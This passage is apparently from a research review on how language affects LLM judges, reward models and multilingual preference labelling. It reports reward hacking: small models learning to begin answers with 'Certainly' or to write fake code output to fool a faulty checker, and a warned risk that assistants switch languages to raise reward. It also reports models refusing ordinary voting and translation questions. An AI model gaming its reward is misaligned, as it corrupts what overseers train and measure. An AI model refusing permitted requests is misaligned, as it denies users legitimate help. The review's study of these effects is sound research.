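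Researchers can avoid translation by producing new text in every language, but then they can't compare verdicts on the same item. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and English, using the same settings, such as topic and length, for each language. GPT-5 mini graded 100 dialogues per model in each language, with instructions in English. The researchers then compared the six models' rankings across languages.

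The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were similar across the three Finno-Ugric languages, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.70. Chung and Freienthal report much less agreement for coherence. Between Estonian and Finnish, tau was −0.38, which would mean that more pairs of models changed order than kept it.

The average grades in the same study contradict this. From Estonian to Finnish, only the top two models change places, and they are 0.01 to 0.02 points apart. Six models make 15 pairs, so 14 pairs keep their order and tau should be 0.87. Chung and Freienthal also give two different values for Finnish and Hungarian, −0.17 and 0.28. The collapse in coherence rankings is probably a calculation error, so it shouldn't count as evidence that judges are unreliable in these languages.

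The rankings did change on another task, in which the judge had to work out the settings behind each dialogue, such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-4.1 mini's dialogues came first in Estonian, Llama-3.3-70B's in Finnish and Claude Sonnet 4's in Hungarian. But the judge was bad at identifying the industry and the problem even in English. The models may also have followed the settings better in some languages than in others, in which case the rankings should differ.

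Chung and Freienthal also had a native speaker translate the judge's instructions into Estonian. No model's average grade changed by more than 0.11 points, and the coherence ranking stayed the same.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) creates pairs with a known right choice without translating anything or paying people to label them. A program damages a good response, for example by cutting sentences, changing numbers or repeating text, and the judge should prefer the original. KC tried this with one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages.

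| Language | Accuracy | Same choice in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% |

In Swahili, swapping the responses changed more than half of the choices. This is a clear reason to be cautious about using such a small model as a judge in Swahili, but the differences between languages are uncertain. Each language had only ten original responses, and they weren't the same ten, so the Swahili texts may have been harder to judge. The responses may also have been damaged unequally across languages, because one method removes capitalised words and other likely names, and the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capitals. KC doesn't state whether the judge's instructions were translated.

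For current models, the best evidence on text that isn't a translated copy comes from Liu and colleagues, who used 5,166 pairs of human-rated responses to prompts in 47 language varieties. The judges received English instructions. Qwen3.8-27B chose the response with the higher human rating on 74.7% of pairs, Jev on 74.6% and GPT-6.1 on 72.0%. GPT-6.1's verdicts on exam questions were by far the most consistent across languages, but it was no better at predicting which response people preferred.

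## Why verdicts shift with the language

A judge that grades a response higher in Hindi than in English may be using a more lenient scale because it is less confident in Hindi. Or the Hindi text may lead it to weigh different things, based on values common among Hindi speakers. A developer would want to correct a lenient scale but might want to keep a real difference in values.

### Higher grades for the same content

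The best evidence on lenient scales comes from *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, which uses Gureja and colleagues' parallel material in 23 languages. Four AI judges each graded about 400 responses per language from 1 to 5, and each response was the worse of a pair. The researchers translated the judge's instructions and a general quality rubric along with the responses, so the results combine the effects of the principle's language and the response's language. The table shows average grades across chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety material.

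| Judge | English | Italian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 3.84 | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.97 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.28 | 3.25 | 3.60 | 3.77 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 2.92 | 2.50 | 2.57 | 3.18 |

Across the four judges, the same content scored an average of 3.71 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. M-Prometheus, a model specialized for multilingual judging, had the largest gap between those two languages. It also graded English well above Arabic, while the other three graded Arabic higher.

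The researchers ran the same responses through four reward models, which produce a score without a rubric. English had the lowest average score, and Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi had the highest. Languages with less web text tended to get higher scores, with a Spearman correlation of −0.81 between the amount of web text and the score. This tendency was weaker among the prompted judges.

"Lower-resource" is relative here, because the dataset classes 17 of the 23 languages, including Hindi and Arabic, as high-resource and the other six as medium. Indonesian, one of the six, had some of the lowest reward-model scores. The pattern may not extend to languages with very little training text. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated a judge's instructions into Yoruba and Hausa, Aya's grades fell sharply.

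Two newer judges had the same leaning. GPT-4.1 mini's average grade varied by 0.55 to 0.63 points between languages, depending on the material, and Qwen3-32B's by 0.71 to 1.28. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6.1 was far more consistent on Liu and colleagues' exam questions, but each question had one right answer, so the result is weak evidence of how it would grade quality on a scale.

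### Where the shift cancels out

A simple model of these results writes the score as

s = q + b

where q is the quality of the response and b is an amount that depends only on the language. For two responses A and B, the difference in scores is

s(A) − s(B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)]

If both responses are in the same language, their b terms are equal and cancel. Suppose response A deserves a score of 3.6 and response B deserves 3.3, and b is 0 in English and 0.5 in Hindi. The table also uses a fixed pass mark of 3.5.

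| Language of A | Language of B | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred response | Responses that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 3.6 | 3.3 | A | A |
| Hindi | Hindi | 4.1 | 3.8 | A | A and B |
| English | Hindi | 3.6 | 3.8 | B | A and B |
| Hindi | English | 4.1 | 3.3 | A | A |

Translating both responses into Hindi doesn't change the preference, but it lets B pass. When only B is in Hindi, the judge prefers B, the worse response, because Hindi adds 0.5 to its score and the difference in quality is only 0.3.

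Acceptance rates under a single pass mark can vary widely between languages. The researchers set each reward model's threshold at its median score over all languages, so that it accepted half of the responses overall. The gap in acceptance rates between the most and least favoured languages averaged 43 percentage points on the harder chat questions and 37 on safety questions. One reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, accepted 23% of the English safety responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. These were the worse responses from their pairs, so the higher rate means that more poor answers got through.

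In one pair of responses, the user asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The better response challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the better response higher in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse response below the threshold in English (−4.51) and above it in Ukrainian (3.57).

The formula also suggests why training on pairs of responses doesn't remove the shift. A preference model learns from the difference between two scores. If both responses in every training pair share a language, adding half a point to every Hindi score leaves all the differences unchanged. The model therefore fits even perfectly consistent labels equally well with any value of b. In reinforcement learning, an assistant might then raise its score by switching to a language with a larger b. The researchers warn of this risk but didn't train a model to see whether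 it happens.

Subtracting each language's average shift from the reward models' scores tests how far a single b per language accounts for the results. This reduced the acceptance gap from 33.4 points to 11.6 on average. The shifts were estimated from the same scores they were used to correct, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new material. Some of the remaining gap arises because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and most spread out in English.

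The model also leaves out effects that depend on the particular response, which made up 18.8% of the variation that remained after the subtraction. These effects don't cancel within a pair, so translating both responses can change a pairwise choice, which b alone could never do. In Yin's test, translation into Chinese changed more than one choice in ten, though some of those changes may be repeat noise.

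### Is uncertainty the cause?

It seems odd that a judge would be more generous in languages it knows less well. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar language lowers the judge's expectations, so an ordinary response looks good by comparison. To test this, they measured how surprising each response was to the language model underlying each reward model:

total surprise = −Σ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is again the probability the model gave to token i. Perplexity averages this quantity over the tokens, but the researchers used the sum because models split less familiar languages into more tokens, and averaging over more tokens would hide the extra difficulty.

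Languages with more total surprise received higher scores. The correlation across the 23 languages was 0.81 when the researchers pooled all four reward models and all the material. When they calculated it separately for each reward model and type of material, it averaged only 0.38 and was negative in two of the sixteen cases.

The surprise figures look wrong for at least some of the models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average surprise per token was 33.5 in English and 34.0 in Hebrew, but a model guessing at random among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would average about 12. Since the average per token hardly varies, a response's total surprise mostly reflects its number of tokens, about 108 for a typical English response and 278 for a Hebrew one. For this model, the correlation between surprise and score may therefore only show that texts with more tokens receive higher scores.

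The researchers also used measures that don't involve token probabilities. They sampled five judgments of each response from Qwen and Llama and measured how much the judgments differed in meaning. Languages with more disagreement had higher average grades, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.65, but among individual responses the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.24. Another measure, based on disagreement among the five components of one reward model's score, had such a high correlation with the score (0.92) that it may largely repeat it.

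Uncertainty, as the researchers measured it, didn't account for all of the language effect. When they predicted each score from total surprise, adding the language as a second predictor significantly improved the prediction in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and material.

They also compared responses within each language. If surprise raises scores, a more surprising Hindi response should score higher than a less surprising Hindi one. This held for all four reward models on reasoning questions. On harder chat questions, three of the four tended to give the more surprising responses lower scores.

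The shift in scores is well established, but its cause is still uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that AI judges prefer predictable text in pairwise choices, but this preference can't explain the higher grades because it would lower the scores of unfamiliar languages. The study has no human grades for the translated responses, so it can't show whether the English scores are too strict or the Hindi ones too generous.

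### Swiss votes in four languages

If the language of a question brings in its speakers' values, a model's answers should lean towards the opinions of people who speak that language. Switzerland is a good place to test this, since its German- and French-speaking regions often vote differently on welfare, the army and relations with the European Union. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models to vote yes or no on 48 national proposals from 2021 to 2026. The models read the government's own summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh, so machine translation can't explain differences in their votes between languages. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the analysis because it refused 98% of the German questions.

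| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
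| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

Llama approved 94% of the proposals in Italian. Since the proposals came from different political sides, this looks more like a general tendency to answer yes in Italian than a reflection of Italian speakers' politics. Mistral approved 82% in Romansh, but that figure is less reliable because it refused to answer 42% of the questions in that language.

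For each proposal, Barmettler compared the gap between German- and French-speaking cantons with the gap between the models' German and French answers. If models took on the views of each language's speakers, the two gaps should rise and fall together. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.231) and not statistically significant (p = 0.114).

With only 48 proposals, the test had about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so a null result alone would be weak evidence against a correlation. But the estimate is negative, with a rough 95% interval of −0.5 to 0.1, so a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

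The comparison has other weaknesses. The models differed little between German and French, so the cantons' votes had little to predict. Only Llama and Mistral shifted significantly. Llama's shifts were between Italian and the other languages, and Mistral's yes rates in German and French were almost the same. The title of each proposal stayed in German throughout, which may have made the answers more alike. Most French text comes from outside Switzerland, so French could bring in values from France or Senegal without making a model vote like people in Geneva.

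### Moral judgments and native speakers

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, gave 13 open models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In one dataset, native speakers of each language had also judged the dilemmas. The models matched the English speakers best, with an F1 of 0.75 out of 1. The scores for the other languages were 0.63 for Spanish, 0.62 for Chinese, 0.57 for Russian, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi.

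If presenting dilemmas in Hindi had led the models to apply Hindi speakers' values, their choices should have matched Hindi speakers' about as well as they matched English speakers'. The low Hindi score could partly reflect poor comprehension or harder dilemmas. But in another dataset, which had Chinese labels and was translated into the other five languages, the models matched the labels best when the dilemmas were in Russian, not Chinese. Farid and colleagues also found no significant link between the models' choices and native speakers' moral values in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

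*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave Chinese and American models surveys on moral values in Chinese and English, sometimes telling them they were Chinese or American citizens. According to Powdthavee's *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), even the Chinese models' answers were closer to those of Western populations, and using Chinese reduced this tendency only slightly.

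Political writing changes with the language in a more complicated way. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic and language, a model wrote passages in favour, passages against and passages meant to be neutral. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two sets.

Verdicts on the neutral passages shifted with the language, but in different directions on different topics. Leans that a language showed across all topics accounted for 1.0% of the total variation, and leans specific to a language and topic accounted for 6.4%, so a single b for each language would miss most of this effect. Amayuelas and colleagues also tested whether the pattern followed cultural values and found no match beyond chance.

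The 11 models shared much of the pattern, possibly because they were all given the same translated prompts. Replacing one word in the request with a near-synonym moved the neutral point by 0.163 units on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language. Translators' word choices could therefore account for a good part of the effect.

### Corruption and tolerance for breaking rules

Powdthavee provides the most favourable evidence for the values explanation. Powdthavee hypothesises that people who live with corrupt officials and weak courts write more tolerantly about getting around the rules, and that models learn this tolerance from text in their language. Six models rated actions such as bribery and tax evasion from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) in nine languages, including Danish, Hindi and Bengali. Powdthavee then compared the differences in ratings between languages with differences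 in corruption, rule of law and press freedom where those languages are spoken.

When the scenarios stated that institutions were failing, the differences between languages weren't significantly correlated with the quality of government. A second study left the state of the institutions ambiguous. Verdicts on these scenarios differed more between languages than verdicts on personal dilemmas about matters such as loyalty (p = 0.007). Powdthavee's main planned comparison was with the explicit scenarios, and there the increase wasn't significant (p = 0.086).

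The differences under ambiguity were only weakly related to the quality of government (r = 0.158, p = 0.206). Excluding Chinese raised the correlation to 0.517 (p = 0.033). Powdthavee argues that Chinese is a special case because safety training and political censorship have separated the models' answers from conditions in China. This may be true, but Powdthavee chose the exclusion after seeing the results and could have excluded any of nine languages. Powdthavee treats the finding as a hypothesis for a new study.

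Verdicts in Hindi were the most permissive in the institutional scenarios, although Bengali speakers live with more corruption by the index that Powdthavee used. The judges in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* also gave Hindi the highest average grade, so models may simply be lenient in Hindi. But general leniency should also affect the personal dilemmas, where the quality of government had almost no relation to the differences between languages. The hypothesis remains open, though the evidence is too weak for a developer to assume that a Hindi verdict represents Hindi speakers.

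### Severity or priorities?

A judge could also become more lenient without changing what it considers important. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) tried to separate changes in leniency from changes in what the judge considers important. They gave models 847 personal dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 from a Chinese dataset, each in both languages, and asked whether the narrator had behaved wrongly. In one case, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

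Overall, the models were more lenient when both the dilemma and the reasoning were in Chinese. To find out why, Li and colleagues used a regression of the form

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + …

where P is the probability of a verdict against the narrator. Each m measures how prominent a moral consideration, such as care or loyalty, is in the dilemma. Each β shows how much that consideration affects the verdict, and β₀ is the judge's general severity. A change of values should reorder the β's for care, loyalty and so on, while a change of scale should move only β₀.

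The considerations ranked similarly across the language conditions, with an average correlation of 0.88, but overall severity changed. Li and colleagues call this "calibration drift, not value drift". It fits the formula s = q + b, since a verdict of right or wrong depends on whether the score reaches a threshold.

A uniform shift doesn't explain every flip, however. It would change verdicts in only one direction, so the flip rate would equal the change in the share of guilty verdicts. When the dilemma stayed in the same language and only the language of the reasoning changed, 19.3% of verdicts flipped, but the share of guilty verdicts moved by only about 7 points. Roughly 13% of verdicts must have changed in one direction and 6% in the other. Li and colleagues ran each judgment only once, so some of these flips may be random variation between runs, and the rest may be effects specific to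 a dilemma.

Their design also compares the effects of the dilemma's language and the reasoning language. Switching the reasoning language changed the share of guilty verdicts about twice as much as switching the dilemma's language (7.2 points versus 3.5 on the Reddit dilemmas). But switching the dilemma's language flipped about as many individual verdicts as switching the reasoning language, and often more on the Chinese dilemmas.

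The reasoning language may not be the only cause of the shift. Li and colleagues told the model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese, which could have prompted it to imitate a Chinese person. When they asked it to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also only about a quarter as long as the English, so the model may have been more lenient partly because it considered the dilemma less thoroughly.

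None of these moral and political studies gave the model a written principle like those in a constitution. The models had to use their own standards, so the values associated with a language could affect their verdicts more than they would under an instruction such as "choose the response that least invades privacy". Even with that instruction, those values could affect how the judge interprets words like "privacy", which the principle does not define.

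### Bilingual people

People may also judge differently in another language. In several experiments, people who read a dilemma in a foreign language were more willing to harm one person to save several others. Psychologists call this the moral foreign-language effect. A common test is the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push someone into its path.

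The effect is small at best. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a meta-analysis that found an effect below the usual benchmark for "small" in dilemmas involving direct contact with the victim. It found no significant effect in dilemmas without such contact, such as those where someone pulls a switch to divert the trolley.

Individual replications have had mixed results. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reported inconsistent results from two preregistered studies. An Italian replication, *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, found that using English weakened people's inclination to follow moral rules but didn't significantly change their decisions when following a rule conflicted with producing the best outcome. Using an Italian regional language also weakened the inclination,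 and both effects were stronger in people who knew the language less well.

The human effect seems to depend on how well someone knows a language, regardless of who its native speakers are, so it looks closer to the uncertainty explanation than the values explanation. Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism. One account is that a foreign language dulls emotion, but *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* cites tests in which lower distress didn't explain the change in judgment. It suggests instead that different reasons and norms come to mind in each language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), an overview, concludes that a foreign language can reduce emotional bias but can also make people less sensitive to social norms.

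These small effects give some support to Mozilla.ai's assumption that a bilingual person would grade a chatbot's answers the same way under an English policy and its Farsi translation. But the experiments asked people for their own moral judgments. To get a human baseline for AI judges, researchers would have to ask bilingual people to apply the same principle in each of their languages, in sessions far enough apart that they forget their first verdicts.

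## Methods for making labels agree, and what they cost

How much a developer should spend on making labels agree depends on how the disagreements affect training. Random label flips usually make the model learn the same preferences more weakly. But if all the flips occur because a translator accidentally reversed one principle, the model can learn the opposite of that principle, even at about the same overall flip rate.

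### Random flips

Suppose a judge working in English prefers response A to response B with probability p. If each label then flips with probability e, whatever the responses contain, the share of labels that favour A becomes

e + (1 − 2e)p

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* found that translating the material into Chinese changed 12.7% of verdicts. Some of those changes may be repeat noise, but 0.12 is a realistic value for e. If p is 0.90, the new share is 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.90 = 0.804, so the labels still favour A, but less clearly. A preference of 50% stays at 50%, and no preference changes direction as long as e is below one half.

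*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) and *ROPO* (2024) apply this formula to direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate preference model. *ROPO* includes a proof that random flips move the learned preference by 2e|p − ½|, which is 0.096 in this example. In a standard preference model, the difference between the scores of A and B equals log[p / (1 − p)], so the flips would also reduce it from 2.20 to 1.41.

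Randomly flipping labels at this rate does limited damage to preference models. In an experiment in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%. About half of the random labels would have favored the right response by chance, so probably close to 12% of all labels were flipped.

A similar formula applies when the judge's yes/no verdicts are used directly as the reward. If the judge wrongly accepts a share a of bad responses and wrongly rejects a share r of good ones, the difference in average reward between good and bad responses shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − r. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their rate. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths test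 after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Developers therefore can't assume that every model will tolerate the same amount of noise.

### One reversed principle

Suppose a constitution has eight principles that the judge uses equally often, and a translator turns "least invades privacy" into "most invades privacy". Every label from the privacy principle flips, so the overall flip rate is 12.5%.

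A preference model receives the responses and the label but not the principle, so the damage depends on what the other seven principles favour. The table shows the average label for response A, assuming a principle gives A a probability of 0.9 if it favours A and 0.5 if it is neutral.

| Pair of responses | Correct labels | 12.5% random flips | Privacy principle reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight principles favour A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
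| Only the privacy principle favours A | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The mistranslation looks exactly like random noise when all the principles agree. But when the responses differ only on privacy, the model learns to prefer the more intrusive one, and more training data would only make it learn this more reliably.

A developer can tell the two situations apart by calculating each principle's flip rate. Random flips would give a rate of about 12.5% for each of the eight, while the mistranslation would give 100% for one and 0% for the others.

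A judge can also reverse a correctly translated principle, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with a Korean double negative. Its rationale described the conversation correctly, and Han and Kim point out that someone reading only the rationales wouldn't catch the error.

Most real flips probably fall between these extremes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a flip as depending on the content of the two responses and how they relate. The formula for random flips overstates the damage to clear preferences if flips mostly affect close calls, and understates the damage to a principle or topic if flips cluster there.

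### What a biased checker teaches

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic errors. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems with a program that checked each answer, and deliberately added faults to the program. Random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result.

Systematic errors sometimes did much more harm. One model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its responses with that word and stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text with an invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

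The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well the trained models did. One faulty checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors in only one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse.

In another test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then recovered. Smaller score shifts could also encourage a model to switch languages, but the test doesn't show how large a shift would be needed.

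Using the correct checker once every ten steps largely removed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. A developer could similarly mix reliable human labels into training, but human judgments about a privacy principle are slower, more expensive and less uniform than an arithmetic program's.

These experiments used tasks with right answers and no preference model, so their figures don't apply to constitutional training. The experiments still show why a developer should look for patterns in the flips before trying to reduce their overall rate.

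### Keeping the principle in English

The remedy that takes the least work is to give the judge the principle in English, whatever language the responses are in. This eliminates the principle-language effect, because no one translates the principle. It needs no extra computation and leaves only one text to maintain.

The evidence mostly favours writing the criteria in English. Eight of the ten guard models in the African-language test did better with the English policy, although the strongest judges in the mR3 experiment chose between responses equally well with a translated rubric. In Han and Kim's test, judges from different companies also agreed more under English criteria (average Cohen's kappa of 0.745) than under Korean ones (0.687). Claude had written the test material, which might have given the two Claude judges an advantage, but excluding them widened the difference (0.731 against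 0.645).

*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* compares the two approaches for judges with extra training in grading. Some judges trained on material entirely in Spanish or Basque, and others on Spanish or Basque responses with English rubrics. When tested with English rubrics, the judges trained with English rubrics correlated at 0.73 with the reference grades, compared with 0.56 for those trained entirely in Spanish or Basque.

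The advantage didn't appear in a second test, which used human grades and different types of task. In that test, correlations were similar for most combinations of training and test language, and training with English rubrics produced larger errors because the judges gave too many 1s and 5s. The reference grades in the first test were artificial, since GPT-4o had written each response to deserve a particular grade.

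Writing the principle in English does not correct for the effect of the response's language. Fu and Liu's judges had English instructions throughout and were still inconsistent across languages. An English principle may also disadvantage some responses, as Liu and colleagues suspected of the Spanish ones in their HealthBench study. It also rules out localising the criteria.

### Translating the responses into English

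A developer can go further and translate each response into English before the judge receives it. The judge then works entirely in its strongest language and can't favour an English response over a Swahili one because of the language, although it will be comparing an original with a translation.

*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) used this method. The researchers wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, such as privacy or free movement, and translated them into seven other languages. They collected responses from eleven models and translated the non-English ones into English. GPT-4.1 then graded each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

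As a check on whether translation affected the grades, another judge, Gemma 3 27B, graded responses both in the original language and in English translation. The two sets of grades had similar distributions in most languages and differed most in Zulu. With the English translations, the average grade moved towards endorsing the restrictions, and more responses received extreme grades.

Samway and colleagues suggest that translation from Zulu lost information. In a separate check that supports this, they translated each scenario back into English and measured how close its meaning was to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.81 for Zulu and between 0.92 and 0.96 for the other languages. But Gemma may also have misread the original Zulu responses. The study has no human grades for those responses, so grades based on the English translations could be more or less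 accurate than grades based on the originals.

Similar distributions can also hide changes to individual grades, so for feedback labels a flip rate would be more informative.

The method requires translating every response, which can be expensive during reinforcement learning because the assistant constantly produces new ones. Translation also removes features that the judge may need to assess. English has no equivalent of *tú* and *usted*, so a judge reading a translation can't tell whether the assistant was too familiar with a Spanish-speaking user. A translator may also correct clumsy grammar, and the assistant would then receive no signal to fix it. These losses matter more for a principle about respect than for one about privacy.

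A cheaper version would keep the original verdict when it matches the verdict on the translation and send only the disagreements to a second judge. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* suggests using a second judge for such language-sensitive cases. If the verdicts differ on 12% of pairs, the second judge would decide roughly one pair in eight.

### Labelling once in English

A third way to rely on English is to judge the English responses once, translate them, and attach each English label to every translation of that response. No judge reads the translations. The labels always agree across languages because they are copies, so their agreement doesn't measure their quality.

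*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained this way. Its developer, Astroware AI, began with a constitution of 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. A language model wrote harmful prompts in English and paired them with harmless prompts that were on the same topic and often used the same alarming words. Other models translated the pairs into 46 languages, and each translation kept its English label. The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts.

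In an earlier version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the guard model learned to treat non-Latin writing as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The model could learn this even if every label was correct, because the training data contained no harmless Chinese sentences. The developers fixed the problem by translating both members of each pair.

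A carried label is correct only if the translation preserves whatever earned the label. The developers therefore checked the translations in several ways:

- One program looked for refusals. A translation model had declined to translate a prompt into Swahili, and its refusal had entered the dataset as if it were the translation.
- Another looked for meaningless repetition, which had affected more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output.
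- For harmful prompts, a second language model checked that the translation still made the same request with the same intent.

The intent check failed for some low-resource languages. In a pilot in Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations, although the developers' other checks and a manual review found them accurate. The developers turned the intent check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. This was reasonable, since the check would have removed nearly all the harmful examples in Amharic. But turning it off leaves fewer safeguards in languages where translation is harder to trust.

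Translation models also leave gaps in the data when they refuse to translate harmful prompts. The developers report that the models typically refused 5% to 20% of these prompts in each language, and more in low-resource languages. A developer translating response pairs for constitutional training would face the same problem, because the worse response in a pair is often the harmful one.

The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 90.9 on seven safety benchmarks, outscoring guard models many times its size. Those benchmarks are mainly in English, so the score is weak evidence that labels transferred to Yoruba are correct.

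Carrying labels over to translated pairs reduces the judgments needed for 1,000 pairs in 46 languages from 46,000 to 1,000, though the pairs still need translating and checking. It might also correct score shifts between languages in the preference model. A developer could pair an English response A with the Hindi translation of response B and keep the English label. A preference model that added points to every Hindi response would then lose accuracy on these pairs.

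The method only works for material that starts in English or has a reliable English version. It can also apply a label in a country where that label is wrong, for example when a medical answer gives an American emergency number.

### When English decides

The last three methods all make labels agree by making every language follow English. One uses the English wording of the principle for every language, another judges English translations of the responses, and the third carries the English verdict over to the other languages. If the English judge has misunderstood a principle, each of these methods can spread the mistake to every language.

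When Jev's verdicts on exam questions differed between English and a low-resource language, the English verdict was usually right. But for the answer about the loan applicant in Nairobi, using the English verdict would have meant discarding the Hindi one, which a human annotator supported.

A developer who uses any of these methods for a principle like the one about privacy still needs a sample of judgments from people who read the principle in their own language.

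### Voting across languages

To label an item by vote, the developer translates it into several languages, runs the judge in each and keeps the majority verdict. This doesn't give English a special role. If every version of the item uses the same set of votes, the label is the same in all languages. Fu and Liu's related ensemble method combines different judges.

*When Languages Disagree* tested voting with a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which decided whether answers were correct. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

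| Test | Original judge | Vote across languages | Reconsidering in one language | Self-evolving method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6 | 49.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Wino-X (common sense) | 67.0 | 50.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Wino-X-Mt | 49.0 | 50.2 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| XStoryCloze (stories) | 74.5 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

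Voting reduced accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0% on XCOPA and from 67.0% to 50.4% on Wino-X, both about the level of random guessing. On the other four tests, it raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

A majority vote across languages can be less accurate than the judge's average across those languages. Suppose a judge rules on three items in three languages. It gets the first item right in all three languages, but each of the others right in only one. Its average accuracy is 5/9, or 56%, but the majority verdict is right on only one of the three items. Voting helps when a judge's mistakes are scattered, but if the judge makes the same mistake in most languages, the vote discards the few correct verdicts.

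In the self-evolving method in the last column, the judge reconsiders when its verdicts differ across languages. It translates the item into several languages, four in the main experiments, and gives a verdict and a rationale in each. If the share of language pairs with matching verdicts is below 0.8, the program gives the judge all the verdicts and rationales and has it try again, for up to three rounds. With four languages, even a 3–1 split gives three matching pairs out of six, or 0.5, so any disagreement leads to another round.

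The full method improved accuracy on all six tests, but part of the gain comes from reconsidering the answer. Reconsidering in one language raised accuracy on XCOPA by 2.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the full method. Stronger judges also improved on XCOPA, with GPT-4.1 rising from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%.

The method makes labels agree more, but not fully. Qwen's Fleiss' kappa on Wino-X rose from 0.22 to 0.39, and GPT-4.1's on XCOPA rose from 0.18 to 0.27. Extra rounds kept increasing agreement after accuracy had stopped improving, so a developer who adds rounds until the verdicts match may end up with worse labels.

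*When Languages Disagree* also reports how often at least one language produced the right verdict. This figure rises as languages are added, and faster than when the judge is rerun in one language. The researchers take this as evidence that different languages contribute different useful information. That may be partly true, but a judge that guesses at random between two verdicts in four languages will be right in at least one of them 94% of the time. Some of the rise could therefore come from guessing in languages the judge handles poorly.

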